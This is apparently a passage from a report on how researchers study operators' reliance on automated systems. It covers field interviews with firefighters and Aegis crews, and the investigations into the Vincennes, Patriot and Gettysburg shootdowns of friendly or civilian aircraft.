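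The exercises and staged emergencies also mostly lack surprise. The DASH crews had read the briefing and knew they were there to test AI. People who expect to be judged on how they use a tool will probably use it more attentively than people on an ordinary shift when a missile appears. The evacuation experiment surprised its volunteers more than any of the military exercises surprised their crews, because the volunteers thought they had come to fill in a survey.

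The simulated enemy is another limitation of these exercises. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helped run DASH 2, described its scenario as "generic red versus blue". Later events have included more ambiguous problems and rules of engagement that change during a run, but the software teams still spent two weeks adapting to the kind of problem the organisers set. A real opponent would also be adapting to the software during that time, for example by finding out which decoys it ranked highest. The software is therefore likely to be less accurate in combat than in exercises, and crews who learned to trust it in exercises may trust it too much.

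Fatigue could increase or decrease reliance. A DASH 2 test run lasted 45 minutes, while a crew in a war may use the same software every night for a month. Theories based on limited attention predict that tired people will check less and accept more. But after a month they will also have seen the software fail in ways that no two-week event reveals, and some crews may have begun to ignore its output. The Army could study this at fairly low cost by planting the same few errors on the second and twentieth nights of a long field exercise.

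## How researchers study operators in the field

Researchers studying a real battle or house fire have to watch what happens or reconstruct it afterwards, because they cannot plant errors as they can in an exercise. A field study examines people doing their real work in its real setting, so it has high ecological validity, but the researchers cannot change one condition while holding the others constant.

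### Watching crews and reading their logs

In embedded observation, a researcher joins a crew for whole shifts and notes what people look at, what they say and how they respond when an alarm sounds, saving questions for quiet periods. Crews may follow the manual more closely while a stranger is taking notes. This effect tends to wear off, but a researcher who stays that long may also start to adopt the crew's point of view.

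Serious incidents are also rare. If one happens every 200 shifts on average, an observer who attends 50 shifts has a 22% chance of seeing one. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) describe riding along with fire crews. The trips helped them understand the work but produced too little data to justify keeping observers on call.

System logs can cover every shift for months, including routine decisions that no one would remember. An analyst extracts each alert, the operator's response and the time between them, then matches these to radio and voice recordings. If someone later establishes what each contact was, the analyst can count how often the crew followed or rejected the system's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

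A log records what the software displayed, which may differ from what the operator noticed. An operator who approves a target after three seconds may have accepted the label without thinking, or may have watched the aircraft for two minutes beforehand and already decided. A log of alerts also has no entry for a drone that both the software and the operator missed.

### The critical decision method

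Interviews can recover some of the reasoning that logs don't record. The critical decision method is a structured interview that reconstructs one real incident, decision by decision. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a procedure that researchers can adapt to the time available. A full interview goes roughly as follows.

1. **Choose an incident.** Interviewers look for a recent one, usually from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. Incidents that involved mistakes are also useful.
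2. **Hear the whole story.** The operator tells it from beginning to end with few interruptions, which establishes the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator.
3. **Build a timeline.** They put the events in order and work out what the operator knew at each point. The operator often draws a map. Going over the events again can bring back details and expose contradictions.
4. **Ask how the operator understood the situation.** The interviewer asks what the operator saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, and what changed their mind.
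5. **Probe each decision.** The interviewer asks what else the operator could have done, why they didn't do it, what information they lacked, and what a novice might have got wrong.
6. **Ask what would have changed it.** A question such as "What if you had done nothing?" can reveal expectations that the operator never put into words.

In an interview, an air-defence operator might describe holding fire on an aircraft that the software had labelled hostile. The operator might explain that they had identified the aircraft before the label appeared, or that the software had mislabelled traffic on the same route all week. A log would show the same override in either case. The interviewer could then ask whether the operator would have fired if the aircraft had been flying lower.

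Klein and colleagues cite evidence that people report unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. This helps researchers who study dramatic fires, but it is a problem for those who study automation, because over-reliance can be routine. An operator who accepts the system's fortieth label of the night without checking it may not remember doing so. Researchers who use this method are therefore likely to find deliberate overrides more easily than complacency.

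### Fire commanders and recognition

The method grew out of research for the US Army on fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief that Gary Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions", and said he just followed protocol.

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have acted differently. By the officers' estimates, about 85% of these decisions took less than a minute. In 127 cases (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked, without considering an alternative. Commanders deliberately compared options in 18 cases and had to devise a new response in the other 11. Eight of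 the 18 comparisons came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it, and they handled it largely through group discussion.

These accounts led to the recognition-primed decision model. In the model's simplest form, an experienced person recognises a type of situation and so knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how to respond. If events don't fit that type, the person stops to work out what is going on. If there is time to check the response, they imagine carrying it out, then use it, adjust it or move on to another. They consider options one at a time and take the first that seems workable.

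One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was dangling from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front and she was face down. He imagined the rescue and realised that turning her over would be dangerous. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He then thought of a ladder belt, which could go on from behind, and ordered his crew to use it. He considered all of this in less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and the woman slipped out of it into the arms of firefighters on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been better.

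Software that offers hundreds of options, as some of the Air Force's experimental tools did, makes experts compare possibilities when they might have recognized what to do faster. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, lists excessive data and pre-processed data among the ways information technology can interfere with expertise. He also cites an experiment in which experienced Navy officers performed worse after being trained to examine all the evidence systematically than when they could look only at what they needed.

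The 81% figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a decision. Commanders usually couldn't name an alternative, so interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. Counting choices the commander never noticed raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. The researchers also did not formally test whether different people would classify the same decision the same way. But they had expected commanders to compare at least a few options, and they asked about deliberate comparison first, which makes it less likely that they led the officers to the answer they wanted.

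The interviews also provide little evidence of how often recognition leads to good decisions, because the researchers studied how commanders decided, not whether they were right. Klein and his colleagues later tested part of the model with 16 skilled chess players, who each looked at four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas were among those 20. Experience can produce good first ideas in chess, where players see the whole board and usually find out when they have blundered. An air-defence crew may see only part of the situation and go years without meeting a real attack, so it has less chance to learn which patterns to trust.

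### Decisions aboard Aegis warships

In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) report using the same method with people much closer to an automated weapon. They interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel and collected 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. Of these decisions, 103 were about what was happening, such as whether an aircraft was hostile. Klein gives a further breakdown from the fuller account that Kaempf and others published in 1996.

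| Type of decision | How the crew made it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? (103 decisions) | Matched features of the situation to a known type | 87% |
| | Built a story to explain the evidence | 12% |
| What should we do? (78 decisions) | Adopted an action without deliberately evaluating it | 78% |
| | Imagined how the action would turn out | 18% |
| | Compared the strengths and weaknesses of options | 4% |

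Most of the incidents were real encounters with potentially hostile forces. In one, the crew explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Such story-building was uncommon, but it was the key part of the decision-making in several incidents.

It was also central to a 1988 incident in the Persian Gulf, when two Iranian F-4 fighters circled closer and closer to an Aegis cruiser and the unarmed flagship it was escorting. The lead fighter locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships, a hostile act that would have justified firing. The cruiser's commander tried to imagine the pilots preparing an attack, but could not see why attackers would make themselves so conspicuous. He concluded that they were harassing him. He broke the radar lock, sent radio warnings and decided how close he would let them come before he fired.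 The fighters eventually flew away.

In more than half of the decisions, the crew was working out what was happening, which software also does when it labels a track. An operator who matches features to a known pattern can be quick and sensible and still be wrong if a feature shown on the screen is wrong. The interviews do not show how often that happened, because the percentages cover how crews reached their decisions, not whether they were correct.

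The effective sample is also smaller than 183, because each incident contributed about 13 decisions, and decisions made by the same crew about the same aircraft are not independent. The accounts relied on memory, but researchers found much the same pattern when they questioned electronic warfare technicians during a simulated task instead of afterwards. According to Klein, only two of the technicians' 38 decisions involved comparing options.

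### What experiments leave out

Field studies can reveal differences between official procedure and what people do. Firefighters are supposed to assess a fire fully before they act, but one of the commanders in Klein's study saw flames coming through a factory wall and put hoses on them before he finished walking round the building. Another went down to a restaurant's basement to look at the fire first, and lost time going back for his hose crew. A third said officers who should know better too often attacked house fires from the back to reduce the risk to their crews, even though this drove the fire further into the house.

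People who work with automated systems also develop workarounds and informal rules. A crew might ignore every alert from one sensor because it has been faulty for months. This would look like disuse in the log, but an observer could quickly learn the reason. Experimenters also decide in advance how their equipment will fail, whereas in the field a radio can fail just as a data link slows down and a senior officer demands more targets by morning.

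Some changes are too gradual for an experiment to detect. For example, two people might check each AI recommendation in January. In March one is away, so the other checks alone, and by June that person is approving recommendations in batches. The crew never decides to trust the software more. Interviewers may miss this drift because the new routine feels normal to the crew, so researchers need repeated visits or months of logs.

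### Investigating accidents

After a crash or mistaken attack, investigators secure the recordings and equipment, interview witnesses and build a detailed timeline. They then work backwards to find what made each step possible. Investigators often have legal powers and technical help that academics lack, which is why the reports on the airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes* and the friendly aircraft hit by Patriot missiles are valuable.

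Investigators also know how the events they study turned out. In psychology experiments, people who know an outcome tend to rate it as more predictable than people who don't. This hindsight bias can make an ambiguous signal look like an obvious warning. The commander who held fire on the F-4s seems perceptive because they flew away. If one of them had launched a missile, the same reasoning would look like wishful thinking, and investigators would ask why he had ignored a radar lock.

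One remedy is to give reviewers the evidence in the order the crew received it, without revealing the outcome, and to include similar cases that ended well. But reviewers will recognise a famous accident, and whoever prepares the file already knows which details turned out to matter.

Accident reports also leave out most cases in which operators corrected the machine. If software wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile and crews reject 90 of those labels, only ten aircraft are in danger of a mistaken attack. Investigators who study those ten will find that the crew accepted the wrong label every time, even though crews rejected 90% of the wrong labels overall.

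Interviews can mislead in the opposite direction, by overrepresenting good decisions. A crew that wrongly ignores a missile warning may not survive to describe it, while a crew that rightly ignores a false alarm is likely to talk about it. Studying near misses and uneventful shifts helps correct both biases, but researchers learn of a near miss only if someone notices and reports it.

### Asking crews how they usually work

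Researchers who interview serving crews, including Ukrainian drone crews, usually ask about normal practice as well as particular incidents. They put similar questions to each person, then group the answers by theme. This is a quick way to learn about informal rules and common faults. But an operator who says "we always check" may be describing the rule they are supposed to follow. Asking about the last three times they checked would probably get a more accurate answer.

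People also have reasons to shape their accounts. A soldier might want to protect a colleague, avoid blame or get better equipment, and a manufacturer that arranges the interviews will probably choose satisfied users. Klein and MacGregor report that people like the critical decision method partly because it lets them tell the stories they are proudest of. This encourages them to cooperate, but the stories they tell are not a representative sample.

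Even an honest witness may be wrong. People under threat often concentrate on the danger and remember little else, and talking to colleagues afterwards can make their memories more alike. In the fireground study, 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview.

People may also not know why they acted. One firefighter ordered his crew out of a burning house less than a minute before the floor collapsed, and credited a "sixth sense". The researchers inferred that he had noticed that the room was strangely quiet for how hot it was, and that water was having little effect. The water was not reaching the main fire, which was in the basement. Their explanation is plausible, but no recording could confirm it.

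Researchers can reduce these problems by interviewing people separately and soon after the event, and by checking their accounts against logs. Klein and colleagues also collected two accounts of the same fire from officers of different ranks. Agreement between witnesses is reassuring only if they haven't already settled on a shared version. Prompt interviews may be impossible while fighting continues.

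### Comparing results before and after

To avoid relying on memory, researchers can compare an outcome, such as friendly-fire incidents per 1,000 missions, before and after a system arrives. But the enemy, the weather, the training and the crews may have changed too. Commanders may also have introduced the system after an unusually bad month, in which case the next month would probably have been better even without it.

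Small numbers of incidents make this worse. Suppose friendly-fire incidents fall from six in one period to three in the next, equally long period. Even if the underlying risk hasn't changed, nine incidents would split at least this unevenly by chance about half the time.

Researchers can compare units that have the system with units that have not yet received it. If missed drones fall from 40 to 25 per 1,000 in units with new software, and from 40 to 32 in units without it, the software might account for seven of the 15 fewer misses. The other eight drones would probably have been caught anyway. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful if commanders equip the busiest units first. Introducing the system in random order would be better, but few armies would agree to that.

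The system can also change how incidents are recorded. If software saves every sensor image, researchers may find mistakes that previously went unnoticed, so recorded errors could rise even if crews make fewer.

### Access and ethics in war

Even fire departments limited researchers' access. Of the ten that Klein and colleagues approached, three refused and one restricted its cooperation, while some of the others chose which officers the team could interview. Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy, because an enemy could exploit a published error rate or a description of a crew's workaround. They also have an interest in hiding embarrassing failures, and outsiders may not be able to tell which motive explains a refusal.

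Researchers with security clearance can see more, but they may need permission to publish. An independent panel could examine classified records and release only totals, such as how many wrong recommendations crews rejected. Readers would still have to trust that the panel received all the relevant records.

Voluntary consent is difficult to obtain when a commander asks soldiers to take part in a study. They may fear that refusing will harm their careers, or that their answers will reach the people who write their assessments. Researchers can recruit them without officers present and withhold their names from the chain of command. In a small unit, though, colleagues may recognise someone from the description of an incident alone.

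An interviewee might also describe an unlawful attack. Researchers should not promise absolute confidentiality if a court could demand their notes or the law requires them to report what they hear. Explaining these limits at the start is fairer, but it will discourage some people from talking about the cases where reliance on a machine did the most harm. Interviews can also revive traumatic memories, so participants need to be able to stop the interview and get help afterwards.

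The people under attack have no say in whether an army tests a new targeting system on them. They may also know things that the operators do not, such as who was inside a building, so a study that interviews only operators could count a mistaken strike as a success. Researchers can sometimes find survivors and relatives, but contacting them may put them in danger, especially where an armed group controls the area.

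## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns by air defence crews

Air-defence systems record much of what their operators see, so investigators can sometimes compare a display with the crew's memory of it, as they did after the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Less is public about the Patriot batteries that hit two friendly jets in 2003, because parts of the official inquiries remain classified. The US Navy has released its investigation of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which hit one of the Navy's own jets in 2024, but blacked out many of the conclusions. Even so, the crews clearly relied on their machines in different ways, and advice that would have helped one crew could have harmed another.

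### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later, the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the consoles showed and which buttons the operators pressed.

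The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft accurately but could not identify its type, so the crew had to work that out, partly from IFF replies. Any aircraft can send a Mode III reply, but Mode II is military. The airliner sent Mode III throughout its flight. However, the identification supervisor's equipment briefly displayed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. Another operator then added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens that the captain used.

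The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas. Its symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his IFF equipment read replies had to be moved by hand, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. The supervisor read a real reply but attributed it to the wrong aircraft, a mistake the design made easy.

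The crew's mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The airliner climbed until the missiles hit it, but several people remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's system | What some crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet | Altitude decreasing |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet, or 10,000 feet and declining |

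The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Investigators concluded that at least one crew member saw this figure and later remembered it as the altitude before the missile hit.

Faulty memory cannot explain everything, though. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported a falling altitude 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, while his own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so convinced an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty thought the coordinator might also have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes.

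In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding discusses an explanation involving the software. Aegis apparently gave the airliner a new track number during its flight and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data about a descending aircraft.

The ship's tapes give this theory some support. A minute or two before the launch, one operator called up the old number for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the airliner's new number, but someone could still have entered the old one.

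Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he was preoccupied with the gunboats for most of that time. The large screens could not show altitude, so he depended on his air-warfare officer for it. The officer could have read it from the console in front of him, but he passed on what his colleagues were shouting. The officer testified that the data "doesn't mean anything" to him, because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

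Automation bias therefore describes this case poorly, because the system had the correct altitude and the senior officers trusted their colleagues instead. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended them by saying that nobody can double-check every report during combat. That is true, but they could have checked this one at a glance, and altitude was among the best clues to whether the aircraft was an attacker or an airliner.

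Rogers showed some caution. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter", but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. When one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, judged that the aircraft was no threat, but his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

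Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it would probably not have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's system, he "might not have engaged".

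The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The *Vincennes* crew had reported 7,800 feet and 445 knots (512 miles per hour), so the Pentagon probably took its figures from them.

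Early attributions also changed after three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. Without recordings like those from the *Vincennes*, outsiders cannot tell whether such a loss involved a wrong label, a misread display or something else, so first reports are weak evidence about how operators used their systems.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot system also made classification errors during the invasion of Iraq, and it could fire without anyone's approval. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower in the sky, where there is more clutter and it can more easily mistake one kind of object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic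 missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

Whether Patriot could fire without approval depended on both the engagement mode and the state of the launchers.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot fires unless an operator stops it |

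On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery, which the rules allowed to defend itself, fired a missile that killed both of the Tornado's crew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, whereas a British inquiry quoted by Ding puts it at about a minute. They may have measured from different starting points. A crew with a minute might have time to question the classification, while a crew with ten seconds could do little more than accept or reject it.

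Commanders then wanted another check before Patriot fired again, so they had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The order to ready the launchers therefore became the decision to fire, even though it sounded like an order to prepare.

Just over a week later, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Ding, such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker detected a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

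The crews could have switched to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers, and Patriot also lets operators abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. If they thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile, they would have expected aborting to let it through.

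The director's belief in the false track explains why the launchers became ready, but the missile launched because the director did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do in that mode. A more sceptical crew might have questioned the track, but understanding the mode could have prevented the launch even if the crew had still believed the track was real.

After this incident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. If there had been, the restriction might have led to deaths.

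### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was helping to defend the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), Navy jets returning to the carrier appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The *Gettysburg* fired two missiles within about a minute. The first hit a jet after the two people aboard had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

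An operator who doubted one source of information had few good ones to compare it with, because several had failed or deteriorated. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to display some replies and did not match others with tracks. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share information, had been deteriorating for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

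But the operators on duty did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were returning. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

An undetected fault can greatly change what a missing IFF reply means. Suppose a working system displays replies from 98% of friendly jets, enemy missiles never reply, and one in ten approaching contacts is a missile. A contact with no reply then has about an 85% chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to about 18%. An operator who has not heard about the fault will judge the contact as if the chance were still 85%, and one who thinks every friendly jet has landed will be even more certain that it is a missile.

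Those operators may have trusted IFF about as much as their information justified. Other people knew about the faults but did not make sure the new shift knew. TWZ also reports that the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, so its crew had less chance to learn where friendly aircraft would be.

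The investigators still faulted the captain, who was responsible for the decision to fire, and called that decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but did not intervene as their training required.

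People were slow to intervene even after the launches. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," and TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. Marine Corps Times quotes a finding that the battle watch captain, apparently an officer on the carrier group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so a quick order might have stopped the second but could hardly have stopped the first. The delay also left the third jet at risk.

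The Navy relieved the *Gettysburg*'s captain about a month later, whereas Fogarty had concluded that Rogers acted prudently. The two investigations used different standards, so their outcomes do not show that Rogers handled his machine better. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had used, while the later investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain by "the totality of information available" to him. They could have faulted Rogers too under that stricter standard, because consoles in the same room showed the airliner climbing.

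### Why one remedy would not have prevented all three

The *Vincennes* crew misread or did not check correct data, the Patriot units had given the machine control over firing, and the *Gettysburg*'s operators trusted broken equipment. The table gives a rough judgement of how three common remedies would have worked in each case.

| Remedy | *Vincennes* | Patriot | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely more on what the system shows | Might have helped, because it showed the aircraft climbing | Would not have helped, because it had the wrong classification or a false track | Probably would not have helped, because it showed friendly jets as unknown |
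| Require a person to approve each shot | Would not have helped, because the captain approved it | Might have saved the F/A-18, but perhaps not the Tornado | Would not have helped, because the captain decided to fire |
| Warn operators about unreliable inputs | Might have prevented the "F-14" label | Might have exposed the false track | Might have prevented the misidentification |

Warnings about unreliable inputs look the most promising, but someone or something must first detect the fault. Patriot would have had to detect that its own track was false. On the *Gettysburg*, people had already noticed the IFF problems, so a simple handover checklist might have achieved as much as new software. Crews can also stop noticing a warning that stays on for weeks, especially if they have no better source of information.

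Teaching crews to be more sceptical of machines in general would be risky. It might have led someone to question the ghost track, but it would have given the *Vincennes* crew another reason to believe a shouted report instead of the console readings. Crews need to know which readings are dependable and how to tell them from unreliable ones in the time they have.

### Training or software development?

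Hawley emphasises training and expertise. In his view, an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system "de facto fully automated", even if the crew can formally veto its decisions. The veto matters only if operators can recognise a doubtful classification, know how to check it and can do so before the system fires.

He describes a Patriot community that valued "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, and much of the remaining training consisted of drills in fixed procedures. An operator could pass these drills without having to decide whether the machine was wrong. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

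Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 working paper, so his diagnosis is not just hindsight. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Still, no well-trained crews faced the same false tracks, so nobody can say how many shootdowns better training would have prevented. Hawley has become less confident in training. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a complex system reliably.

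Ding focuses on decisions that officials and contractors made years before the crews arrived. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers write the requirements, design the system, build it, test it and deliver it in that order. Operators give most of their input during testing, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, leaves some weaknesses undiscovered and makes known faults hard to fix.

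Ding's evidence about the *Vincennes* includes an interview with Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis for the contractor RCA in the 1970s and had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without this, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, and sometimes did the arithmetic on scratch pads during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would discuss a specification document with the developers in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding also notes that Fogarty's report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

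Ding cites a Defense Science Board review which found that Patriot's IFF technology performed poorly in Iraq and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Ding's stronger example is a 1991 failure in Saudi Arabia, where Patriot did not intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had grown worse the longer the system's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

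Ding's theory is less useful for predicting which systems will fail. The waterfall process was so common in military software that it must also have produced many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. He contrasts the waterfall systems with software that the Air Force developed by a different method and used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but planning an evacuation is very different from identifying a target in seconds. Better displays help only if people look at them. An altitude indicator on the large screens might have changed Rogers's decision, but one on the air-warfare officer's console might have gone unread.

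Hawley and Ding disagree less than their emphases suggest. Hawley warns against blaming Patriot's operators too much and traces their mistakes partly to developers' decisions, and Ding relies on Hawley for some of his evidence. To find out whether to improve training or display design first, researchers could give experienced and inexperienced crews the same ambiguous tracks on old and redesigned displays. Training would deserve priority if experienced crews did well on both displays, while display design would deserve it if even experienced crews failed on the old one.

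The *Gettysburg* case supports both of them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and its short summary does not mention IFF. But Navy officials told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives.

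### Changes after the Patriot shootdowns

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory recommended that the Army require more expertise of operators and redefine their roles to give them meaningful oversight. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) counts a decision as "positive human control" only if it comes from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. An operator who approved a shot without considering whether the target was real would not meet this standard.

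The Defense Science Board likewise recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, which crews need when the system works as expected, from adaptive expertise, which they need when it does not. They recommend building adaptive expertise on routine expertise, with clear performance standards, qualified instructors and detailed feedback after exercises. They also warn that short training and frequent job changes stop many operators from developing adaptive expertise.

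Army officials also concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough to decide whether to fire, and tested a larger fire coordination centre modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. The new centre could give a better view of the battle, but would help only if the larger team could still act in time. The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both had combat information centres and still shot down aircraft by mistake. More people can catch more mistakes only if they check the evidence separately. On the *Vincennes*, everyone on the circuit heard one petty officer's reports of a falling altitude, and nobody corrected them.

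The unit that tested upgraded Patriot software in 2006 completed its training events, but its soldiers did not reach the intended level of performance. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and conditions that could lead to them, remained "all-too-frequent". Because the soldiers were poorly prepared, the test could not show clearly whether the new software and the coordination centre worked well.

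According to Hawley, the Army had accepted by 2017 that Patriot was not always right. It had added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

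Hawley does not want people to approve every shot, because he thinks a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm a crew that supervises the system too closely. He thinks crews therefore need to practise giving the system more autonomy as well as reducing it. The F/A-18 incident suggests that they should also practise switching between modes, and that this training should cover what each order does in each mode.

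### What the accident files leave out

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements by including a case in which a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 but did not hit it, and the pilot fired at the battery.

Both figures leave out the friendly aircraft that crews tracked without firing, so neither measures the risk that Patriot posed to a friendly aircraft. Like most accident records, they also leave out the errors that operators caught. The same two shootdowns could have happened if crews stopped almost every wrong engagement, in which case they would need better software, or if they stopped none, in which case they might need better training.

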